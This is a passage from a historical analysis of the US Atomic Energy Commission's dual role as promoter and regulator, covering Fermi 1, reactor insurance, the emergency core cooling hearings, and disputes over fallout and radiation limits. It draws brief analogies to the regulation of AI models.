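The unions then went to court over a narrower question, whether the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled by two votes to one that it did, declared the permit illegal and ordered construction to stop within fifteen days. Judge Warren Burger dissented, refusing to believe that the AEC would call an unsafe reactor safe to rescue the people who had invested in it. The company got a stay and kept building while it and the government appealed.

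On June 12, 1961, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had intended a step-by-step process and that the AEC could leave its final judgement on safety until the second step. Nuclear technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve a problem while building the plant. Justice William Douglas answered that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The justices did not decide whether Fermi 1 was safe, because Congress had left that question to the AEC.

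The AEC allowed the reactor to start up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident was much like the surprises Brooks had described ten years earlier, though it did not cause the public disaster that the most cautious advisers had feared.

Mazuzan and Walker, who wrote their history for the NRC but controlled its conclusions, criticize the commissioners. They find that the AEC's handling of the letter, the witnesses and the contract made it look "overzealous in pursuing its promotional functions" and damaged confidence in its judgement on safety. They are kinder to the regulatory staff. Price's reviewers had no research of their own and had to reconcile what the company, the advisers and the AEC's reactor developers told them. Everyone in the field knew that one bad accident could destroy the young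 industry, so even a devoted promoter had a strong reason to care about safety. That reason works best against dangers people already believe in, and is less help when optimists and pessimists disagree about how likely a danger is, as they did over Fermi 1.

### Accident insurance and WASH-740

While the AEC was reviewing Fermi 1, it was also helping to write a law to insure reactor owners. Francis McCune of General Electric had warned Congress in 1954 that a major accident could cost more than any contractor or insurance company owned. By 1956 insurers had formed pools to offer about $60 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had ever offered any other American industry. Reactor companies said this was too little. Consolidated Edison told the Joint Committee that it would build its planned reactor near New York but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance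 problem.

The AEC's staff wanted the government to pay all damages above the private insurance. They argued that nobody could set a realistic limit and that a low one might leave victims without full compensation. The Joint Committee preferred to cap the government's share at $500 million. James Ramey, its staff director, had suggested that figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. Anderson, who had once run an insurance agency, doubted that Congress would approve an unlimited commitment.

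Commissioner Willard Libby accidentally helped Anderson's case. In May 1956 he estimated for the committee that if a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat released all its radioactive material in a moderately populated area, it might kill twenty to fifty people and do $50 million to $200 million of property damage. Anderson asked why, in that case, $500 million was not enough.

On June 4 the commissioners decided to support Anderson's bill if it looked more likely to pass than their own, and told their lawyer not to question its main features. Nine days later the AEC sent the committee new damage estimates based on electrical output, since a reactor's heat output is several times larger. For a plant producing 200 megawatts of electricity, the size of one planned at Dresden, Illinois, property damage might reach $900 million. The committee kept the $500 million limit, and the AEC did not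 press the point. Vance told the committee that passing some bill that session mattered more than which one, because without a bill the reactor programme would be delayed. The AEC had good safety and compensation arguments for its own bill but dropped them to keep companies investing.

The bill failed in 1956 because of a separate fight over whether the government should build reactors itself. In March 1957, before Congress took the bill up again, the AEC published a much fuller accident study, WASH-740. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about thirty miles from a city of a million people. In their worst case, half of the reactor's radioactive fission products escaped into the air and the weather carried them towards people. They estimated this could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage.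 They considered such an accident extremely unlikely, but had no operating record from which to calculate the odds.

That August, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price. It added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million from private insurers and limited everyone's liability for an accident to that total, about eight per cent of the worst-case damage in WASH-740. The law gave victims a fund they could claim from even if the company went bankrupt. But it also left them to bear any damage above the limit unless Congress voted more money, and it reduced the financial pressure on owners to prevent the worst accidents. Representative Chet Holifield had objected that the 1956 bill would encourage private companies to take undue risks. He wanted the government to build the early reactors itself at isolated sites.

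In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study, because utilities were ordering much larger reactors and the insurance law would soon need renewing. A larger reactor holds more radioactive material, so the same kind of failure does more harm. The update estimated that the worst accident could kill as many as 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the results. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that a major accident had become less likely but could do more damage, without giving figures. The AEC released the working papers in 1973, after critics demanded them. Officials had some reason to worry that people would misread a frightening number with no reliable probability attached, but the AEC had published such numbers in 1957, with an explanation, and Congress had passed the insurance law anyway.

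### The 1961 separation and the regulators' budget

The AEC began to separate its regulators from its promoters during the Fermi 1 dispute. From September 1956 the commissioners held separate meetings for regulatory business. For the hearing, they set up a special staff whose members could not advise them on the decision. Until then, the same officials had often done both jobs. In 1956 Harold Price had helped draft the insurance bill that the industry wanted while his division reviewed the Fermi 1 application.

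In 1961 the AEC moved its regulatory staff from the general manager, who also ran the reactor development programme, to a new director of regulation. Price, the first director, reported directly to the five commissioners, so regulators no longer had to send their recommendations through an official whose main work was building things. But critics thought this was not enough, because the same five commissioners still ran both sides. The commissioners asked Congress for reactor money, divided the budget and had the final say on licences. The regulators also still depended on the development side for most safety research, including the work on emergency cooling that later caused a public dispute.

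The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), its report on the bill to break up the AEC, shows how the two sides fared under this arrangement. The committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished" beside the development side, and printed budget figures from the Office of Management and Budget:

| Fiscal year | Civilian reactor development and regulation ($ million) | Regulation only ($ million) | Regulation's share |
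|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 239 | 9 | 3.8% |
| 1970 | 229 | 12 | 5.2% |
| 1971 | 232 | 16 | 6.9% |
| 1972 | 287 | 27 | 9.4% |
| 1973 | 335 | 45 | 13.4% |
| 1974 | 386 | 54 | 14.0% |
| 1975 (proposed) | 506 | 68 | 13.4% |

These figures support the committee's complaint better for 1969 than for 1974. A low share does not prove neglect, because developing a reactor costs far more than reviewing one. The regulators' budget grew sixfold from 1969 to 1974, while the number of nuclear plants running, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 247, so spending on regulation per plant rose from about $87,000 to about $219,000. The regulatory figures also leave out most safety research, which the development side managed. The budget office expected the new regulatory agency to spend $53 million on that research in fiscal 1975, almost as much as the AEC's whole regulatory budget the year before.

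But the regulators still had few resources of their own. In 1974 they had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees and one laboratory, in New Brunswick, New Jersey, worth $1.7 million. The AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion in total.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations also said that the commissioners worked on new technology while a director of regulation supervised safety from day to day. It said the AEC needed the director because development involved so much more money, staff and equipment than regulation. The 1961 change had freed the regulators from the general manager, but it also made it easier for the commissioners to leave safety to the director.

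## Who controlled the safety research: the emergency cooling dispute

After 1961 the AEC's regulators had their own director, but they still depended on the reactor developers for most of their technical evidence. Even with honest staff, strong legal powers and enough money to review every application, a regulator in this position can lack the facts it needs, because someone else decides which tests to run, when to run them and what to publish. In independent safety research, the regulator or another body with no stake in the results makes those decisions. An AI agency that relied on companies' own tests of their models would have the same problem as the AEC's regulators.

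The AEC's regulators felt the lack of such research most in the dispute over emergency cooling systems, which are meant to protect a reactor's core after the reactor loses its water.

### What happens after a large pipe breaks

When a reactor runs normally, the centres of its fuel pellets are at about 4,000°F, and flowing water keeps the metal tubes around the pellets, called cladding, at about 600°F. In the worst loss of water that engineers considered, the largest pipe feeding the core breaks completely and water pours from both ends. The water is under high pressure, and much of it turns to steam as it escapes. Engineers call this rapid emptying a blowdown. The pellets are still hot and radioactive decay keeps heating them, so the cladding temperature climbs.

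An emergency core cooling system has to cover the core with water again within a minute or so. Some systems flood the core from tanks and pumps, and others also spray it from above. The water can cool the fuel tubes only if it can flow between them, and hot tubes swell and narrow the gaps. The zirconium alloy they are made of also reacts with steam at temperatures well below its melting point. The reaction gives off more heat, along with hydrogen that can burn or explode, and it makes the metal brittle. If the emergency water arrives too late, the shock of the cold can shatter the brittle tubes, and the core may collapse into a heap that water cannot get through.

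According to Primack and von Hippel's *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1974), an account sympathetic to the AEC's critics, the core would start to melt within minutes if the emergency cooling system failed. It would melt through the six-inch steel vessel within an hour and through the building's concrete floor within about a day.

### Why containment was no longer enough

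Until the mid-1960s the AEC treated the building around a reactor as the last defence. It assumed the building would hold in the radioactive material even if the core melted. That assumption was credible for small reactors, but utilities had begun to order much larger ones. Consolidated Edison's planned Indian Point 2, on the Hudson River north of New York City, would produce 916 megawatts of electricity, three times as much as the reactor already there. A larger core gives off more decay heat, and Walker explains that manufacturers did not enlarge their containment buildings in proportion. A molten core might now melt through the floor, or cause a steam or chemical explosion that broke the building open.

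The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards took up the problem in the summer of 1966, while reviewing Indian Point 2 and another large reactor, Dresden 3 in Illinois. Its members were willing to approve both if they had better emergency cooling. But they also drafted a letter urging the AEC to look for designs that could withstand a melted core if the emergency cooling failed. The commissioners asked them not to send it. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman, feared it would hurt the industry and proposed a task force instead. The advisers agreed, though some protested.

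William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC paid. In October 1967 they reported that they could not be certain a containment building would hold after a meltdown, but that existing emergency cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent one. Public safety now depended on those systems, which nobody had tested in a working reactor that was losing its water. Ergen and a minority of his colleagues thought many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no indication of its findings. The AEC's regulatory staff told the safeguards committee that the existing test data were not adequate.

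### Milton Shaw's control of the research money

The AEC planned to fill this gap with the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho in which engineers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. They planned to start with electrically heated models and first use nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC did not expect to use nuclear fuel until late 1974.

As head of the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, Milton Shaw was in charge of both LOFT and the development of the breeder reactor, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted more than anything else from his division. In the late 1960s, when the Vietnam War was straining the federal budget, White House budget officials refused the increases that the AEC wanted for safety research. Shaw moved money from research on ordinary water-cooled reactors to breeder safety. Walker reports that spending on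 water-reactor safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Primack and von Hippel cite the *Science* reporter Robert Gillette, who found that $12 million, or 8.5 per cent, of the money Congress had voted for reactor safety research from 1965 to 1968 went to other purposes or remained unspent.

The regulators could complain about these choices but not change them. Like the safeguards committee, they asked for a study of designs that could survive a meltdown, and Shaw's division ignored them. Peter Morris, who directed reactor licensing, protested that his staff could not always find out what research projects cost or when they would finish. Walker thinks stronger protests would have been futile, because only the commissioners could overrule Shaw and they agreed with him.

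Shaw caused only some of LOFT's delays. The AEC had first designed LOFT to study an accident that was left to run its course, and in 1967 it decided to test emergency cooling instead. Both Shaw and the regulators thought the change essential, but the redesign brought construction almost to a halt for two years. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, also managed the work poorly. Shaw added to the delay by making Phillips build the test reactor to strict quality standards, so that a faulty part would not spoil the results. An independent research office would have met most of the same problems, but its director would not have had to fund a breeder reactor as well.

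Reactor manufacturers did not want to fill the gap. They considered their designs safe and thought the AEC spent too much studying very unlikely accidents. Budget officials asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it was already licensing plants as safe. This was awkward to answer because the agency had to justify its requests for test money by stressing how much it did not know, while also showing that it knew enough to license plants.

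### The Idaho tests of 1970–71

In November and December 1970, engineers in Idaho ran four small tests to prepare for LOFT. They built a simple model of a pressurised-water reactor, one of the two main commercial types, with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the model, let its water escape through a break and then injected emergency water, which computer programs had predicted would cool the core. But high-pressure steam blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of that water flowed out through the same break. The contractor's preliminary analysis found "little or no cooling".

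The model differed from a power reactor in ways that made this result more likely. It had only one loop of pipe to carry water to and from the core, while commercial plants had two to four. In a full-size plant, emergency water might still reach the core through an unbroken loop, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But they showed that the computer programs could be badly wrong, and manufacturers relied on such programs to show that real systems would work. One scientist who worked on the tests was fairly sure that engineers could flood a real core, but said they could not "quantify the margin of safety".

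Experiments on cladding at Oak Ridge raised further doubts. Industry tests had suggested that tubes would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but Oak Ridge researchers found they might swell by more than 100 per cent. Manufacturers said cladding would hold at temperatures up to 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

Harold Price, the director of regulation, asked a task force under his technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, to work out what the results meant for plants awaiting licences. Hanauer learned from one of Shaw's assistants that engineers had already taken the Idaho model apart to build a better one, and that there was no money to reassemble it. Unless more money arrived, eight of the twelve researchers on that work would lose their jobs within months. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" Hanauer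 asked. He had to judge the evidence but had no power to order another test.

In June 1971, soon after the troubling cladding results began to appear, the AEC stopped paying for the Oak Ridge experiments. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, wrote that his staff were "astounded", because no one really knew what would happen in a core that had lost its water. Money was short anyway, so the timing does not prove that the AEC wanted to avoid bad news.

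The AEC tried to keep the bad news private. It told the Joint Committee about the Idaho tests only after two members had heard about them on a visit to the site. On May 13, AEC officials asked the committee for more research money. George Kavanagh, Shaw's superior, conceded that the AEC might not have been allowed to make the request if the situation had been less worrying. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on May 26.

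### The interim criteria

By then the AEC was reviewing more than fifty applications, and some parts of the country were short of electricity. The Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays, and the AEC's licensing boards wanted to know whether emergency cooling worked. On June 19, 1971 the commissioners announced interim criteria without waiting for Hanauer's task force to finish.

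The new rules required each owner to show by calculation that after a loss of coolant the cladding would stay below 2,300°F and would cool before it became brittle. No more than one per cent of the cladding could react with steam or water. Because of what it had learned from Idaho, the AEC also required owners to assume that any emergency water injected during the blowdown would miss the core. This water could be a quarter to a third of the total. Some plants would have to run at lower power to meet the rules, with an expected cut of seven or eight per cent at two reactors at Turkey Point, Florida.

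Two of the AEC's own experts objected to the whole approach. On June 1 Morris Rosen, who headed the regulatory branch that analysed safety systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, told the task force that the computer programs could not predict performance well enough to be a basis for licensing.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, made the dispute national. It had joined the licensing case for the Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. In July 1971 it published a report that called emergency cooling systems "likely to fail" and demanded a halt to new operating licences. The Idaho tests did not justify such a confident prediction. In a better-supported second report, in October, the group pointed out that the AEC's calculations assumed the core would keep its shape, although fuel rods at Oak Ridge had swollen,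 buckled and burst hundreds of degrees below the permitted temperature. In December the licensing board for Indian Point 2 told the AEC that it too had serious questions about the criteria. The AEC decided to hold one national hearing to avoid arguing the matter again for every reactor.

### The hearing of 1972–73

The hearing opened in January 1972. By April 1973 it had taken 122 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The seven main participants included the regulatory staff, the reactor manufacturers and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of environmental groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists supplied the coalition's technical case. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, did the analysis. Daniel Ford, who had studied economics, questioned witnesses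 alongside the coalition's lawyer, Myron Cherry.

Much of their best evidence came from inside the AEC. When they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency released internal memos that revealed widespread doubts among its staff. Other documents reached Cherry in unmarked envelopes. Norman Lauben, a member of the task force behind the interim criteria, testified that one number in the computer programs could be wrong by 20 per cent. Others said this was within the uncertainty of measurement. Lauben said that with an error of that size, a system that met the criteria might not prevent a meltdown. Hanauer disagreed, but conceded that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, the metallurgist whose Oak Ridge tests the AEC had stopped, read out the names of 28 colleagues in the laboratories and the agency who he said shared his concerns.

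Curtis Haire managed safety research for Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that now worked on water-reactor safety in Idaho. He testified that his reports went to Shaw's office before publication, and that his company had been forced to remove almost everything about what the failed tests meant for emergency cooling. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" and defended the practice, saying that reports should contain facts, not speculation. Haire thought Shaw's division wanted to avoid answering public questions about safety. Shaw said that the interim criteria were adequate and that he had written his testimony alone, but when Ford asked which documents he had consulted, he could not recall any.

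Some of the dissenters lost their positions. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Haire's company later gave him a different job but denied that his testimony was the reason.

The AEC's leaders did allow some dissent, however. James Schlesinger, Seaborg's successor as chairman, told Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, that his staff should testify "fully and without reservation". The regulatory staff called five witnesses from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet, knowing that some disagreed with it, and also made its own two dissenters available. It noted that the intervenors had been able to question other participants' witnesses for more than fifty days. But the AEC refused to let the intervenors subpoena anyone, and the safeguards committee answered questions only in writing.

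Weinberg replied to Schlesinger that the AEC should have involved the laboratories as closely in writing the interim criteria as it later did in preparing testimony. His complaint points to a practical problem with the regulators' dependence. They heard much of the laboratories' advice in public, under hostile questioning, months after writing the rules.

In the autumn of 1972, while the hearing was still under way, the AEC told its licensing boards to set the emergency cooling issue aside and proceed with seventeen new plants. It said the country badly needed the plants and that they were safe enough. Kendall concluded that the outcome of the hearing had never been in doubt.

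In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who had replaced Schlesinger as chairman, took water-reactor safety research away from Shaw's division and gave it to Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the safeguards committee. Within weeks she demanded and received Shaw's resignation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own research office, began work well over a year later.

### The final criteria

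The commissioners issued the final rules on December 28, 1973 and adopted most of what their regulatory staff had proposed in April.

| | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding | At most 1% of all the cladding could react; no separate limit on damage to a tube's wall | New limit of 17% of the wall's thickness |
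| Swelling and bursting of tubes | No explicit calculation | Owners had to calculate the effects |

The AEC used both limits as proxies for its actual goal, a core that would keep its shape so that water could go on cooling it. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces the numbers mainly to experiments at Oak Ridge. Hobson, a researcher there, heated pieces of cladding in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings. When cladding reacts with steam, its outer layers become brittle while the metal in the middle can still bend. At 275°F, roughly the temperature of the water refilling a core, the rings kept some ability to bend as long as the brittle layers made up no more than 44 per cent of the wall. The regulatory staff converted this into a 17 per cent limit on the share of the wall that had reacted with steam, which was easier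 to calculate.

The temperature limit came from six samples that Oak Ridge had held at 2,400°F for only two minutes. All of them broke without bending, although more than 65 per cent of each wall was still metal that should have bent. Zirconium absorbs more oxygen at higher temperatures, so even the middle of the wall had become brittle. A limit on oxidation alone would not have prevented this. The commissioners wrote that the data would not support a limit above 2,200°F, so the 2,300°F they had allowed in 1971 was too high by their own later standard.

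The changes the staff proposed satisfied neither side. Every manufacturer except General Electric had asked for looser rules than the interim ones. Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic", because the AEC still lacked experiments showing that the cooling systems would work. The staff thought some reactors might have to run at up to 20 per cent below full power until their owners improved the cooling.

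### Bias and honest uncertainty

Later experiments mostly supported the 1973 limits. Chung and Garde (1979) cooled hot, oxidised tubes suddenly with water and found the limits conservative. Hache and Chung reviewed two more decades of tests, including Japanese ones in which researchers clamped the tubes so they could not shrink freely as they cooled. Even in those tests, the limits held for new cladding. But cladding that has absorbed a lot of hydrogen, as some does after long use or near a burst, can become brittle before 17 per cent of the wall has reacted. Nobody at the 1973 hearing seems to have known this. By 2008 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been working on new oxidation limits for a decade (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2008). In its later research, the commission kept the 2,200°F ceiling but took hydrogen into account in the oxidation limit.

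These results show that the AEC chose reasonable limits for the cladding, but not whether emergency water would have reached the core of a full-size reactor in 1971, the question the Idaho model had raised. Walker thinks the open questions about emergency cooling proved solvable, given enough time, money and effort.

Much of the dispute was therefore honest disagreement among competent people about an accident that none of them had seen. The AEC's management of its research is stronger evidence of bias. Shaw's division spent less on water-reactor safety just as utilities were ordering large water-cooled reactors, and it cut researchers' conclusions out of their reports. The commissioners then issued rules before their experts had finished, mainly for political reasons, according to Walker. There was a case for some of these decisions, but together they let licensing get further ahead of the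 evidence. A regulator can end up favouring an industry in this way even if its reviewers fairly judge the evidence they have.

Independent control of the research would have let the regulators publish the Idaho results in full and decide for themselves whether to continue the Oak Ridge tests. It would not have guaranteed them more money or faster progress on LOFT. Ray's reorganisation gave safety research its own director without breaking up the AEC, but Primack and von Hippel thought the main problem remained because Kouts still worked for commissioners who also promoted nuclear power.

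## An agency judging its own hazards: fallout, radiation limits, waste and environmental review

Utilities owned the reactors in the emergency cooling dispute, but the AEC itself created many of the country's other radiation hazards by testing bombs and making plutonium. It also set and enforced the safety rules for this work.

Self-regulation differs from a dual mandate in who creates the hazard. An agency with a dual mandate wants a company's project to succeed, but it can still refuse the company a licence, the company pays for any repairs, and outsiders can join a hearing or sue. An agency that creates the hazard itself has no licence to refuse and pays for repairs from its own budget, and if it finds a danger, it has to admit that it exposed people to it. Removing its duty to promote the industry would not solve this problem. An agency that tested bombs and had no interest in commercial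 power would still be judging its own tests, and an AI agency that trained its own frontier models would be judging its own models.

### Fallout from the weapons tests

Fallout is radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles on the ground. Strontium-90, one of its most worrying ingredients, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from soil and grass into milk and collects in people's bones. The AEC ran the nuclear tests, held much of the data on their fallout, and told the public how dangerous the fallout was.

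In 1954 debris from a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The AEC published a report on fallout in February 1955. Strauss had wanted to publish it sooner, but other officials, especially Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, delayed it. In the report, the AEC described the power of the new bombs frankly. It also concluded that fallout from testing was no hazard to public health and that the small risk was worth taking for national security. Before the report came out, Ralph Lapp, a physicist and writer, had worked out the fallout pattern from Japanese data and a speech by an AEC commissioner, and had published it.

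The AEC sought outside opinions. Strauss asked the National Academy of Sciences for a study, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. In June 1956 the academy's scientists agreed that fallout had so far given Americans much less radiation than X-rays or natural sources. But they concluded that any dose to the reproductive cells, however small, does some genetic harm.

The critics' best argument was about how the AEC described the risk. At congressional hearings in 1957 the geneticist A. H. Sturtevant pointed out that a tiny risk to each person could harm many people when a whole country shared it. AEC officials often compared fallout with driving or swimming, but people choose to drive and swim. Lapp reminded the committee that in 1955 an AEC spokesman had claimed that fallout would have to increase "by a million" to do harm. That claim was hard to defend because every scientist at the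 hearings agreed that no dose was too small to cause genetic damage. Mazuzan and Walker report that several witnesses still praised the AEC for paying for independent research without pressing scientists to support its position.

The AEC lost more credibility in 1959. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had tested heavily in 1958, before a planned pause. Strontium-90 in New York City's soil had risen sevenfold since 1954, and some Minnesota wheat contained more than the recommended maximum. On March 21 Senator Anderson of the Joint Committee released two letters the government had kept secret. In one, General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department told the committee that debris in the upper atmosphere came down in about two years, rather than the seven the AEC had estimated, and that more strontium-90 had fallen on the United States than anywhere else. In the other, Commissioner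 Willard Libby disputed Loper's figures but conceded that seven years was probably wrong and suggested four.

Libby said the difference was not very important. He had a point about strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years. About 5 per cent decays in two years and about 15 per cent in seven, so most of it reaches the ground either way. But the public learned from a senator that the AEC had privately abandoned its own estimate. Walker and Wellock think the AEC's habit of putting weapons and promotion first gradually undermined public trust in its safety work, including its regulation of power reactors.

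Five days after Anderson released the letters, a committee advising the surgeon general recommended giving the US Public Health Service "ultimate authority" over radiation safety. The committee had some stake in the matter, since most of its members worked in public health. The government instead set up the Federal Radiation Council in 1959 to advise the president and guide federal agencies. The council could not give the AEC orders, and it took its numbers from the same private committee of experts that the AEC used. The AEC also had a seat on the council. Seaborg (1988), in *Introduction to the Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg*, lists the council among the bodies whose meetings he or his representative attended between 1961 and 1969 as AEC chairman.

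In 1963 a treaty ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and most people stopped worrying about fallout. Scientists still did not know how many people a very small dose of radiation would harm if millions received it.

### Why the AEC's own plants opposed stricter limits

The rad measures the radiation a body absorbs, and the rem adjusts that amount because some kinds of radiation do more harm than others. In the 1960s the AEC let workers at licensed plants receive an average of 5 rem a year, and a member of the public living at a plant's boundary could receive 0.5 rem, or 500 millirem. The Federal Radiation Council recommended an average of no more than 0.17 rem a year for large groups of people, slightly more than the 0.15 rem or so they already received from rocks, cosmic rays and other natural sources.

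Most power reactors released far less than the AEC allowed. According to Walker, only one of the eleven running in 1968 put more than 20 per cent of the permitted radioactivity into water. One released 57 per cent of the permitted amount into the air, and the others all released less than 3.4 per cent. The AEC had also set the limits cautiously, by assuming that someone stood outdoors at the plant's boundary all day, every day.

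In July 1968 Forrest Western, who directed the AEC's division of radiation standards, suggested telling companies to keep releases "as low as practicable", as the council already advised. More reactors were coming, and he did not want them to use up the whole allowance just because it was there. The following March, after a consultant had advised Minnesota to set limits far below the AEC's, Western proposed cutting the radioactivity that power reactors could release into water to one per cent of the existing limit. The regulatory staff thought companies could manage this without much difficulty or expense.

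Other parts of the AEC objected strongly. The division that made plutonium and tritium for bombs said stricter limits would be very expensive "without any corresponding increase in safety". The division working on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, such as digging canals, feared for its whole programme. The naval reactors division was "emphatically" opposed. Western's rule covered none of them, but they expected pressure to apply it to every nuclear operation. They also thought lowering the limits would amount to admitting that the existing ones were dangerous.

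Commissioner Theos Thompson, a nuclear engineer, sided with the divisions and added that no one had shown harm at the existing limits, that inspectors could not enforce a limit too low to measure, and that a power station needed some margin so that a brief fault would not force it to shut down. These were reasonable points, but the divisions' objections are the clearest evidence that self-regulation affected the rules for private companies. The stricter limits would have been harder for the AEC's own plants to meet than for the utilities, and people who spoke for those plants had a say in the decision.

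On October 23, 1969, the commissioners rejected the new numbers and agreed only to add the words "as low as practicable". Four months later, under growing public criticism, they voted to include numbers as design goals, but the Joint Committee stopped them. Representative Chet Holifield had defended the existing limits at public hearings, and he told the AEC he would stop supporting it in Congress if it changed them. The AEC published the phrase without the numbers in March 1970.

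### Gofman and Tamplin's calculation

By then two of the AEC's own scientists, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, were attacking the limits in public. Gofman, a physician and chemist who had once been Seaborg's student, led a programme that the agency had set up at its Livermore laboratory in 1963 to study the effects of fallout. Tamplin, a biophysicist, ran one of the programme's research groups.

Tamplin entered the dispute by criticizing Ernest Sternglass, a radiation physicist at the University of Pittsburgh who claimed in 1969 that fallout had killed 375,000 American infants. Sternglass had noticed that infant deaths fell more slowly after about 1950, and he blamed the bomb tests for the slowdown. Tamplin thought the figure was at least a hundred times too high, and credited antibiotics and living standards with most of the earlier fall. But he still calculated that fallout might have caused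 as many as 4,000 infant deaths. John Totter, who directed the AEC's biology and medicine division, liked the criticism of Sternglass. He asked Tamplin to publish his own estimate separately, in a more technical journal, but Tamplin refused.

In the autumn of 1969 Gofman and Tamplin turned to the 0.17 rem limit and asked what would happen if everyone in the country received that much every year. They estimated 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. With the population of the time, the arithmetic works out like this:

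- **Dose:** 0.17 rad a year for each person, throughout life.
- **Population:** about 200 million, which makes a combined dose of 34 million person-rads a year.
- **Estimated harm:** 17,000 extra cancers a year, counting cases and not deaths.
- **Implied risk:** one extra cancer for every 2,000 person-rads.

A person-rad is one rad received by one person, so 2,000 person-rads could mean one rad each for 2,000 people or a tenth of a rad each for 20,000. Gofman and Tamplin based their estimate on people who had received large doses, and assumed that harm was proportional to dose, even at small doses. They later raised the estimate to 32,000 cases a year, nearly doubling the implied risk.

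They admitted that nuclear power had exposed nobody to anything like this dose. They objected to the government allowing it, and at first asked for the limit to be cut by a factor of ten.

The AEC gave two main answers. It pointed to strong but inconclusive evidence that a dose spread over years does less harm than the same dose received all at once, which would mean Gofman and Tamplin had exaggerated the risk. It also said that the whole population could never receive the permitted dose, because the limits applied at plant boundaries and most people lived far away. Victor Bond of Brookhaven National Laboratory said Gofman and Tamplin had given a "fictitious dose" to a "fictitious population". Thompson estimated that all the nuclear plants running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer a year.

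Thompson's estimate is compatible with Gofman and Tamplin's, because his covered actual releases and theirs covered permitted ones. The AEC's answer was good evidence that nuclear plants were not causing thousands of cancers, but a poor defence of the limit. If plants released so little, a much lower limit would have cost them little. Representative Craig Hosmer asked Thompson about this at a hearing in October 1969, and gave up after Thompson and two colleagues failed to answer him properly. The AEC's weapons and naval divisions had given their reasons inside the agency days or weeks earlier.

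Gofman and Tamplin's arithmetic about the limit held up better than Walker suggests. He calls their estimates implausible, which is fair if they were predicting the effect of nuclear power. In January 1970 the Federal Radiation Council said it would review the evidence, and it gave the job to the National Academy of Sciences. In 1972 the academy's committee estimated that 0.17 rem a year to everyone would most likely cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year, with a range of 3,000 to 15,000. Many cancers are not fatal, so this is not very far from Gofman and Tamplin's 17,000 cases.

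### How the AEC treated the two scientists

The commissioners considered making laboratory scientists clear their public statements, but preferred to let other scientists criticise Gofman and Tamplin. But Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, pressed Tamplin to change a paper that called for a halt to building nuclear plants. Both men became much angrier after this. Gofman told an audience in March 1970 that there was "not a shred of honesty" in any AEC official, and science journalists noticed that such attacks were losing the two men support among their colleagues. They also got some facts wrong. Tamplin, for instance, wrongly said that the government assumed in its rules that radiation was harmless below a certain dose.

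In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. The AEC blamed budget cuts and said his work had a lower priority. Livermore had lost funding, and Gofman, who lost two of his twelve staff, did not consider that a punishment. Walker could not establish who made the decision about Tamplin, but he concludes that it was retaliation. Tamplin's work had become a low priority only after he began to criticise nuclear power.

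The AEC's hold over experts, which had hampered the unions in the Fermi 1 hearing, was as strong in the study of radiation hazards. In 1969 it paid for about 90 per cent of the country's research on the health and environmental hazards of radiation. Much of that research was good, and the critics used some of it as their evidence.

### The 1971 design goals

While the AEC's biologists were rejecting Gofman and Tamplin's tenfold cut, its regulatory staff were privately proposing a larger one. In June 1971 the AEC finally announced that it wanted companies to design reactors so that someone living at the boundary would receive no more than about 5 millirem a year in normal operation, one per cent of the legal limit.

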